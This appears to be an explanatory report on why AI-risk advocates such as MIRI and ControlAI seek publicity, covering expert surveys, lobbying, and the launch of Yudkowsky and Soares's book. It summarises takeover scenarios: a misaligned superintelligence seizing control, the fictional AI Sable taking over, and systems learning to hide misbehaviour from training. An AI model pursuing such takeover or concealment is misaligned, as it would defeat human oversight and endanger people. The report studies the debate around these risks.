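# Taking the Warning Public: Why AI Safety Researchers Seek Media Attention and Publish Popular Books, and What It Costs

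## The warning, the people who give it and how it reached the public

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone, or permanently and severely reduce humanity's power over its future. Some AI researchers think this risk is large and near enough that governments should act now. For years they debated it mostly among themselves. Since about 2014, and far more since 2023, they have also made their case to the public through popular books, newspapers, podcasts and television. In this report, an *advocate* is anyone who publicly warns of the risk in order to change policy or behaviour, whether or not they do research.

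### What the advocates fear

The warning is about AI systems more capable than any that exist today. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, including science, military planning, persuasion and the design of further AI. *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The advocates fear that some company will build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, and that humanity will not get a second attempt.

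*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains why Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think an AI failure would kill everyone, when other engineering failures kill dozens or thousands. Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the most pessimistic advocates, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. Their argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers run an optimisation procedure that adjusts billions of numbers using trillions of words, rather than writing a language model's behaviour line by line as they would in ordinary software. Nobody can read off from the numbers what the finished system will do. Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to behave as if it wanted things. A chess program, for example, guards its queen because doing so wins games, which doesn't require it to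 have feelings about the queen. But the goals that come out of training may differ from the ones the engineers intended. Similarly, evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, but those humans also came to crave ice cream.

A weak AI with odd goals is a nuisance, but a superintelligent one could, on this account, think thousands of times faster than a person, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that no human would anticipate. It would not need malice to kill people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites an old line of Yudkowsky's that a person is "made of atoms that it can use for something else". Engineers could not learn from the accident, as they do from a plane crash, because they would be dead.

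If an AI system can design a better one, which then designs a better one still, people may also have very little time between a system they can control and one they cannot. This idea, called *recursive self-improvement*, was abstract for decades. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that it has become plausible because current systems can program, do mathematics and research, and work coherently for long stretches. He notes that AI companies are starting to pursue it.

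The definition covers disempowerment as well as extinction. In the scenario that researchers call gradual disempowerment, companies and governments hand one function after another to AI, each for sensible reasons, until people no longer have any effective control, all without a machine attacking anybody. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* described this scenario to general readers in October 2026. The headline was fair, because a slow loss of control has no villain or date and is therefore harder to make into good television.

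### Who the advocates are

They agree on the warning more than on what to do about it, and they stand to gain and lose different things.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Nonprofit researchers like them sell no AI, so they would lose no revenue from a halt, but they depend on donors who already take the danger seriously. The best-known academics are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind current AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger and has put the chance of disaster at between 10% and 50%, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), an essay by a blogger who sides with the advocates. Bengio began campaigning publicly the same year.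 Both men have authority because they helped to invent the technology they are warning about.

People who give the warning while working at AI companies are in a stranger position, because they are paid by the race they want to be able to slow. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading firms called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) if the risks outran human oversight. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, read the appeal as part of a shift from voluntary commitments towards formal governance. A rule that binds every company would disadvantage the signatories much less than restraint by their own employer alone, so one would expect them to prefer it even if they were entirely sincere.

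Former staff have less to lose by speaking out. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a clause forbidding him to criticise it, though according to Alexander this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Campaign groups need allies to get the laws they want. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, all of which campaign on extreme risks. Other endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. A union that worries about its members' jobs can sign such a declaration without holding any view on superintelligence.

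Much of what these groups do in public is a hunt for *earned media*: coverage that a speaker gets because journalists or hosts choose to give it, as opposed to paid advertising. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists opinion articles, press commentary, speaking engagements and guest appearances on podcasts. (The institute's own podcast, which the report also mentions with pride, falls outside the term, since no outsider decides what goes into it.)

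*Reach* and *salience* are two measures of success that are easy to confuse. Reach is how many people a message gets to, regardless of how long their attention lasted or what they took from it. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about, which can differ from what they say when a pollster raises it. In September 2026, the website of a San Diego television station ran Brown (2026), *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, an explainer for people who had perhaps never met the argument before. The article extended the argument's reach, but a reader could believe all of it and still care more about everyday concerns such as rent.

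### How far the experts agree

The best evidence comes from a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times. The latest round, from 2024, covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Grace and her colleagues asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and Alexander reports that over half put the chance at 10% or more. About 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

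The 2023 round's methods are the easiest to inspect. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to around 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues, and 2,778 replied, or 15%. Each respondent got one of three versions of the extinction question at random. One asked about future AI advances in general, another about human inability to control advanced AI, and the third about the next 100 years only. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%. The median answer was 5% on two versions and 10% on the other. For the general version, the mean was 16.2%, much higher than the median, because a minority of very worried researchers pulled it up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also uses this mean as its benchmark.

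In the same round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The typical respondent is therefore an optimist who still sees about a one in twenty chance of catastrophe. Advocates can fairly cite the survey to support the claim that the risk is serious, but it doesn't support the confidence of Yudkowsky, who once told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI.

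Alarmed researchers may have been more likely than calm ones to answer the survey. AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, and some recipients would have known this. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered any question stayed until the last page. In the most telling check, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

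That check makes it hard to believe that a committed faction produced the result, but it also means that many of the answers are guesses by people who had barely considered the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, however skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" without naming any mechanism. AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are rough. Grace defends the survey by saying that people used to assume, falsely, that nobody in AI was worried, and she is plainly right on that narrower point.

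The answers are also two or three years old, which is a long time in this field. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a newer poll about policy, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests that the unease has spread beyond the campaigners, though it doesn't give a probability of extinction.

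LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, is the most prominent sceptic. He now runs an AI company and says he is not worried. He has long held that today's language models will not lead to superintelligence, and that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Other researchers specifically doubt that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a field divided over recursive improvement, in which many reject the idea of an "intelligence explosion" altogether.

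Kraus takes a middle position, probably the most useful one for a newcomer. He thinks the case for doom depends on three unknowns: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. He points out that evolution had no engineer who could stop the process, run tests and make changes. An AI bent on taking over would face billions of people and perhaps billions of other AI agents. Visible harm from weaker systems might frighten governments into acting early. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to each point, arguing for example that the other agents might side with one another and leave humans out. Kraus finds the replies inconclusive and adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

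### From specialist debate to front pages

Early on, people who worried about superintelligence had reasons to avoid publicity. They expected ridicule, and some feared that a clumsy message would do lasting damage or draw more people into building the technology. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, explained that they had polled experts in 2012 and 2013 partly because the subject worried some people while others ignored it or considered it "science fiction". Small groups discussed strategy among themselves. In October 2013, Yudkowsky debated it with a few others, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The record of that debate is 62 pages long and probably had few readers.

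Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the warning to a larger audience. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, and his book was difficult but sold well. Some of its admirers went on to found AI companies. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking also gave public warnings in 2014. The physicist Max Tegmark published *Life 3.0* in 2017. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, published *Human Compatible* in 2019 and proposed building machines that remain unsure what people want. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century. These authors mostly asked for more research and more care, and did not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

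That request came in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which the public could try for itself. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories included Bengio, Russell and Musk. No major laboratory paused. A week later Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

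The document that drew in the industry's leaders was much shorter. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Amodei signed too, but nobody signed for Meta, where LeCun then worked. The organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to bring the risk further into the *Overton window*, the range of policies people can propose in public without having them dismissed. The sentence contained no policy, mechanism or date, which is surely partly why the heads of rival companies could sign it. The press release was less careful. The signatories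 had agreed only that the risk should be a priority, but the headline placed it "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about its size.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for readers with no background in the field. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher's warning of human extinction made national news, and AI pioneers backed it, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

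## The argument for taking the warning to the public

Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone might do research, take a job at an AI company or ask a minister for a meeting instead of going on television. To show that a popular book or podcast tour is a better use of their time, they need several further claims, which build on one another roughly as follows.

1. Superintelligence poses a serious risk, and it may arrive soon.
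2. Technical research will not remove the risk in time.
3. Governments must therefore slow or control the development of AI, and they are able to.
4. Governments will not do so without public demand, or at least *political cover*: enough visible support for a politician to act without looking foolish.
5. Books and media appearances can create that demand or cover.
6. The gains outweigh the costs.

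A reader who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all six together only about a 26% chance. The argument can survive that low figure, because a campaign with poor odds can still be worth running when everyone's life is at stake and nothing else has better odds. MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, makes the same comparison. In the update explaining its new strategy, MIRI called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and said every other plan it knew of was even less likely to do so.

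### How MIRI arrived at it

MIRI makes a good test case because it spent two decades on other approaches. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for a plan its leaders could believe in.

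Two developments in 2023 led MIRI to take its warning to the public. First, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which suggested that less time remained for research. Second, people outside the field were more receptive to the warning than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's TIME article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Malo Bourgon, now MIRI's chief executive, attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. MIRI announced its change of course in early 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the institute had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, "relatively speaking", more hopeful about an agreement between governments to stop frontier AI development.

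MIRI now ranks policy and communication above research, and it regards communication as a means to policy. It wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Meanwhile, it asks governments and companies to set up an "off-switch", meaning the laws, controls on computing power and procedures that would let them halt dangerous development if they decided to.

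In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI listed the people it has to persuade. Policymakers and their staff come first, because they can pass the laws. But some of them lack the background to judge the claims, so MIRI also wants to reach their advisers, especially those with experience in national security. It wants to reach the general public because elected politicians like to please their constituents. It also keeps talking to technical readers, partly because they make the most committed allies and partly because only they can test its arguments properly.

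MIRI's plan for reaching the public is conventional. A person hears of the danger on a talk show, looks it up, finds a book or website that explains it, and then follows MIRI for reminders. Several people advised MIRI to take a more diplomatic tone, but it declined. It argued that plenty of other groups already soften the message, that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that no softened version would persuade a government to act as drastically as MIRI wants. MIRI does not organise protests. It also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, since he was already short of time and energy, and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

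### Whether the danger is near and research too slow

The size of the risk affects what an advocate can reasonably ask for. At 5%, the typical estimate among the surveyed researchers, an off-switch looks like a sensible precaution that sacrifices little, while a worldwide halt means giving up large benefits to avoid something that probably would not happen. At Yudkowsky's much higher estimate, the halt is obviously right. So two people who both consider the risk serious can need quite different campaigns.

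Timing matters as much. If superintelligence were fifty years away, researchers could keep working and officials could change their minds slowly. But in a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was nine years until artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. If anything, progress since then suggests it will come sooner.

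The claim about research is more contentious. In a statement to the Senate forum, Bourgon wrote that humanity was "nowhere near solving" alignment and might need several generations to do it. A commenter on MIRI's update replied that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, many of them with similar intellectual backgrounds. Sciences often look stuck until somebody finds the right concept, as physics did before Einstein, when physicists were searching for the ether.

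This is a good objection, because MIRI's failure is evidence mainly about the approaches MIRI tried. Safety researchers also disagree about whether AI systems could soon do alignment research themselves. If they could, the pace of past human work would be a poor guide to future progress. Another participant in the same discussion was comfortable assuming that nobody would solve alignment in time, but said that without that assumption they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

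If safety research were on course to succeed, the argument for a public campaign would fail, and donors should pay for more researchers instead. But advocates need to show only a fair chance that the research won't be finished in time, because a slowdown would also give researchers more time.

### Whether governments could slow it

Until 2023 MIRI itself had little hope for an international halt. Enforcing one seemed so obviously difficult that MIRI preferred to bet on alignment, where it had made very little progress.

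One difficulty is deciding what to ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules exist (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A law that covers only what everybody would recognise as superintelligence may apply too late, but one that covers the precursors takes useful products away from people who already have them.

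A ban in one country could also simply move the work to another. MIRI therefore asks for an international agreement, and has compiled statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures to show that China is willing to engage. Such statements are easy to make, but they do count against the claim that China would refuse even to talk.

If no government or group of governments could enforce a slowdown, advocates might persuade the entire public without making it any safer. The off-switch proposal is the most sensible response to this doubt. Governments would build the ability to stop AI development before committing to stop it, so everyone would learn fairly early whether a stop could be enforced.

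### Voters or lawmakers

Governments may not need public pressure, only someone to explain the problem to them. The campaign group ControlAI has tested this more thoroughly than anyone. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave to UK parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. The group started with no contacts in Parliament. It asked each politician to support a public statement that mentions the risk of extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

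At first, staffers and MPs warned her that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get. Support then grew steadily to about 40 or 50 as she gave more briefings. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and the numbers rose faster.

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, and only about three staff had worked on persuading them. Nearly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. ControlAI's British subscribers, meanwhile, sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which directly produced an estimated five to ten signatures. That is one signature for every one or two thousand emails, against one for every two meetings. (lgonza and a co-author belong to a community that works with ControlAI,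 as they disclose, and their figures for the campaign come from ControlAI.)

Meetings are a better way than podcasts to gather lawmakers' signatures, but signatures don't make law. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a House of Lords debate on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel then introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. It was a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In September, Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Andy Burnham to back the bill and that the government had declined.

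Ministers, rather than ordinary members of Parliament, were apparently the obstacle, and ministers hear mostly from the AI industry. For roughly the period of ControlAI's campaign, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the technology, and about one with ControlAI.

Public demand might make the difference here, and British campaign history offers some support. In 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, in which around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs asking for a climate law. 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, the government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and Parliament passed it in 2008. A Greenpeace campaign that began in 2023 collected 223,737 pledges from voters but led to only modest direct contact with politicians. Most people in 2005 also already accepted that climate change was a problem, an advantage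 that AI campaigners lack. One clear success is weak evidence that public pressure works, but the briefings have not yet led to any law.

The two methods also help each other. ControlAI's statement opens by citing the Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who had already called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so its briefers relied on political cover from an earlier public campaign. García Martínez adds that constituents' emails made the problem more salient to MPs, whether or not they led more MPs to sign. The evidence is therefore stronger that politicians need cover than that they need mass demand. An advocate can provide cover with a few hundred respected names, which is much easier to achieve than a bestseller.

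Another option is to influence AI companies from inside. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented from the new strategy in a footnote to the update, partly because she expected more from influencing decision-makers at these companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Company leaders have since become somewhat more open to slowing AI development. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, which MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) noted with approval. By December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing a law to slow the most advanced work.

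Insiders may deserve some of the credit for this. But a company that asks for a law is in effect admitting that it can't slow the race alone, so slowing it still depends on governments and what would make them act. Companies are also likely to propose rules they find acceptable. AI safety experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) thought Amodei's law would still allow dangerous progress.

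### What listeners take away

MIRI's early evidence that publicity works was the traffic on TIME's website and the question Schumer asked. Both show that people were paying attention, and Schumer's question shows that a senior politician could now raise the subject without embarrassment, but neither shows that voters were demanding anything. It is also hard to say how much Yudkowsky's article contributed, because ChatGPT had just appeared and Hinton and Bengio had started speaking out.

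A more basic worry is that people will hear the message and learn the wrong thing from it. Karnofsky (2023) gives an example in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. An advocate wants to convince a friend that AI could soon be enormously powerful, and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The advocate starts with the power, because the friend won't care about the danger without first believing in the power. But the power is also easier to understand, so the friend accepts only that part and sets out to make sure that the right people build AI first.

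Karnofsky calls this way of seeing the problem the "competition" frame, as opposed to the "caution" frame, in which everyone may lose if people rush. He wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases, and that he worried especially about national security officials, who are used to thinking about staying ahead of other countries. MIRI particularly wants to reach advisers with that background.

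Karnofsky was also uneasy about people learning that AI is dangerous without learning why. If some AI systems misbehave and alarm the public, and companies then train the misbehaviour away, people who don't know that a system might only have learnt to hide it will conclude that the problem is solved. He wanted listeners to understand the argument well enough to discuss it in detail, and thought that slogans such as "AI development should be illegal!" could do more harm than good. He was asking for high *message fidelity*, meaning that what the audience understands and repeats should preserve as much of the original argument as possible.

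MIRI partly agrees with this, despite its bluntness. It thinks politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they "actually get it", and it relies on books to provide the depth that a talk show can't. But it is unclear how many people go on to read the books. Karnofsky expected better results with people who hear from a speaker often than with anything viral. Someone giving a briefing in Westminster can also notice a misunderstanding and correct it on the spot, which an author can't do. In 2026 MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. It hopes that people who come for those subjects will become more willing to hear about extinction.

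A voter can want a law without following the whole argument for it. Such shallow support may well be enough for an off-switch or compulsory safety tests. It's much less likely to last through a fight over a worldwide halt, which would deprive people of products they like while the industry offered them something milder. If media appearances mostly produce shallow support, they suit a moderate campaign better than they suit MIRI's.

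### The price of changing course

Publicity can damage an advocate's reputation and provoke opposition, and it also takes campaigners away from other work. Thiergart thought research was what MIRI did best in the long run. In her view, government advisers, regulators and company decision-makers needed more technical arguments about the risk, preferably backed by experiments, and philosophical arguments for the public were a lower priority. A harsher commenter on another copy of MIRI's update predicted that the institute would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research.

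An institute such as MIRI, whose main research programme has failed, gives up relatively little by stopping that work. A productive alignment researcher who becomes a full-time campaigner gives up a good deal more, so the switch could be worthwhile for MIRI but not for people who follow its example.

Another critic saw a risk in staking so much on the claim that alignment is hard. If alignment seemed to improve over the next few years, whether or not the improvement was real, MIRI and its allies might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other warnings. The reply was that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong about alignment. That principle is admirable, but it doesn't help advocates who made more modest claims and whom the public may not distinguish from MIRI.

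### Reasons that do not depend on winning

An advocate who rejects much of this argument could still have good reason to speak, such as a duty to warn. If a researcher sincerely believes that strangers' lives are in danger, those strangers are surely entitled to hear about it, even if no one expects a treaty to follow.

Bensinger comes close to saying this in *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book*. He writes that MIRI staff think the race is happening because too few people know of the danger and some who do are afraid of looking silly. He knows of no better solution than to state the situation plainly to as many people as possible. He justifies this by the hope of changing humanity's course, so his argument is still partly strategic. But the point about looking silly holds without that hope, because embarrassment is a poor excuse for not telling people about a threat to their lives.

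The duty to warn depends on the risk being serious, but not on it being as high as Yudkowsky estimates or on books creating political demand. It limits what advocates may say more than the strategic case does. Someone who warns people because they have a right to know must give an honest estimate, including doubts, and can't choose whichever version moves the audience most. The duty also weakens if the warning itself would increase the danger, so Karnofsky's story about the friend is a problem for this argument too.

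Another argument for informing the public is democratic. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". The public could therefore refuse even if every scientist were satisfied, perhaps because people did not want machines to take over their work or their decisions. This argument does not depend on any particular probability of extinction, but it commits advocates to accepting the public's decision. An informed public might decide to go ahead, and someone who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone would find that decision very hard to respect.

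Finally, publicity brings in staff and money. At the end of its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI invited readers to apply for jobs and said it would soon hold its first fundraiser in five years. ControlAI invites supporters to join local Citizens Chapters, and lgonza, in a comparison of campaigns, concludes that donors should give more to ControlAI. A book that changed no laws could still be worthwhile if it led a few talented readers into alignment research. But donations and job applications are poor evidence that a campaign is creating public demand, because an organisation can grow for years on the support of people who already agreed with it.

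## What a book launch is for

By 2025 Yudkowsky had been giving much the same warning for about twenty years, and anyone could read it free online. When Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, he and Soares were using a commercial publisher to publicize an existing argument rather than to announce a discovery. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, Collier dates the core of Yudkowsky's argument to online writings from 2005 to 2008 and advises newcomers to read those instead.

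*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is short, at 256 pages according to its Wikipedia article. It begins by explaining why superintelligence would be dangerous, continues with a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world, and ends with the case for a treaty. MIRI tested the text on focus groups of people who knew nothing about the subject. Replies to better-informed sceptics went into a free online supplement.

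### What a publisher adds

A book's publication date gives newspapers a reason to run a story now about a view the researcher has held for years. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* reported the warning as news, although it mentions that Yudkowsky was giving such warnings long before the current AI boom. According to MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!*, the launch took 18 months of work, mostly out of sight. By publication day the New York Times had profiled Yudkowsky, The Atlantic had printed part of the second chapter, and AARP, the American association for older people, had put the book in its autumn preview, where a blog post about alignment would probably not have appeared.

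A book is also released more than once. The British edition came out two days after the American one. According to MIRI's newsletter (2026), Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian translations were on sale by March 2026, and Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese ones were scheduled for that spring. In September 2026, Linß reviewed the German edition as a new book for the news agency KNA (*Maschine gegen Mensch*, 2026). The bookseller The Nile (2026) lists the British paperback of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a release date of 17 September 2026, a year and a day after the American launch.

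Publishers send out advance copies and print the most favorable replies on the cover as endorsements. This book's endorsements came from well outside AI: Ben Bernanke, who once ran the US Federal Reserve, the geneticist George Church, a retired three-star general and several former White House national security officials. Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, whose politics are far apart, both recommended it. Such endorsements give nervous officials some of the political cover they need. In *Today might be my last birthday*, an advocate who talks to governments lists them among the things that make people in office pay attention.

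People can endorse a book without agreeing with its main claim. Yoshua Bengio called the book's scenario "thought-provoking" and said that exploring such possibilities helps bring out the risks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommended the book as a way to understand why many people consider superintelligence uniquely risky. Neither man committed himself to the claim in the title. Publishers also don't print replies from people who disliked their advance copy. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement, under *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, that the warm reactions from national security professionals are a promising sign that the time is right for a real discussion. They are probably right, but we can't infer much from those reactions about how many of the professionals expect everyone to die.

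The biggest audience comes from interviews, because hosts and editors routinely make room for authors with something to sell. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, considers the view that a book is "a ritual object used to power a media blitz", which leaves a paragraph or so in the public's memory, so hardly anyone has to read the book itself. Yudkowsky and Soares list CNN, the BBC, ABC News, NPR and WIRED on their book's website among the outlets that mentioned it. Between them, they also appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show*, *Breaking Points* and Sam Harris's *Making Sense*, and Soares went on Bannon's podcast, *War Room*. MIRI says their appearances drew millions of views. Alexander, writing before publication, wrote of tens of thousands of people encountering the argument at chapter length.

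Bestseller status is also a credential that outlasts the launch. In September 2026, the news outlet Zeteo commissioned a pair of essays for and against the warnings of extinction. Introducing *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026), Zeteo's editor described Soares as the co-author of a New York Times bestseller, which was by then a year old.

A book gives the smaller group who read it the whole argument in order, which an interview cannot. A reader who finishes it can at least say which step they reject. Alexander says most people know the case for AI danger the way they know the *Odyssey*, having heard of it without reading a line. MIRI published discussion questions and offered to support reading groups, possibly with free copies. The Center for AI Safety was perhaps more realistic about how much people would read. *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* offers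 a summary of the book to people who have read it, and invites them to sign up for the Center's newsletter.

### Pre-orders and the bestseller list

A weekly bestseller list ranks books by that week's sales, and pre-orders count toward the first week. Suppose 5,000 people each want one copy of a book. If they buy it at an even rate over a year, it sells fewer than 100 copies a week, too few to make any bestseller list. If they all pre-order it, all 5,000 sales count in the first week. This is why authors urge people who would have bought the book anyway to pre-order it.

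Early orders also help a publisher decide how many copies to print, and a place on the bestseller list can bring in buyers who have never heard of the author. When a reader of *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* asked what the ranking meant, another replied that, as far as they knew, bookshops give it a decent amount of weight. A book that makes the list once can carry the word "bestseller" on every later edition.

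MIRI announced the book in May 2025 and took pre-orders for four months. At least one reader wondered why anybody who thought the threat was imminent would hold back the text. Staff replied that this was about as fast as publishing goes, and that they expected a self-published book to reach a much smaller audience. In a summer newsletter titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI offered two online events to people who pre-ordered, one with Soares and the popular blogger Tim Urban and one with both authors. It also ran a competition to design advertisements. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, mentions in *AI #134* that he saw an advertisement for the book on the subway in release week. Supporters told each other that American orders counted most towards the bestseller list, that about ten copies was fine, and that the list's compilers might penalise a bulk order of more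 than fifty. They also asked people to buy only copies that somebody would read.

The book reached number 7 on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction, on the lists dated 5 October. MIRI later thanked its community for helping and said the book might not have made the list otherwise. The rank therefore partly reflects how well people who already agreed with MIRI coordinated their purchases. There is nothing scandalous about this, since any author with a loyal following can do the same, but it makes the rank a poor guide to how many strangers bought the book. MIRI's accounts of the launch give ranks but no sales figures.

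Other advocates are using the same method. Geoffrey Hinton's popular book, *Smarter Than Us*, written with Patchen Barss, was open for pre-order in autumn 2026. The website for journalist Garrison Lovely's 2026 book, *Obsolete*, has praise, a row of newspaper logos, a list of events and a page on how to help.

### What the reviewers made of it

Some reviewers more or less accepted the book's case. Mowshowitz wrote in his *Book Review* that he was less confident than the authors but agreed with a weaker version of their title: if anyone builds it, "everyone (probably) dies". He added that the core ideas would be new to the vast majority of potential readers. According to the Wikipedia article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, David Shariatmadari of the Guardian found the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and urged anyone who cares about the future to read it.

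Others rejected the book outright. Stephen Marche, who reviewed it for the New York Times, likened it to a Scientology manual, and reading it to being stuck with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. Neither comparison has any bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill anyone. The title put some people off before they started. In *Book review*, Williams (2026) calls it hyperbolic. He had spent the year reading about AI from both sides and had left this book off his list, though he eventually reviewed it.

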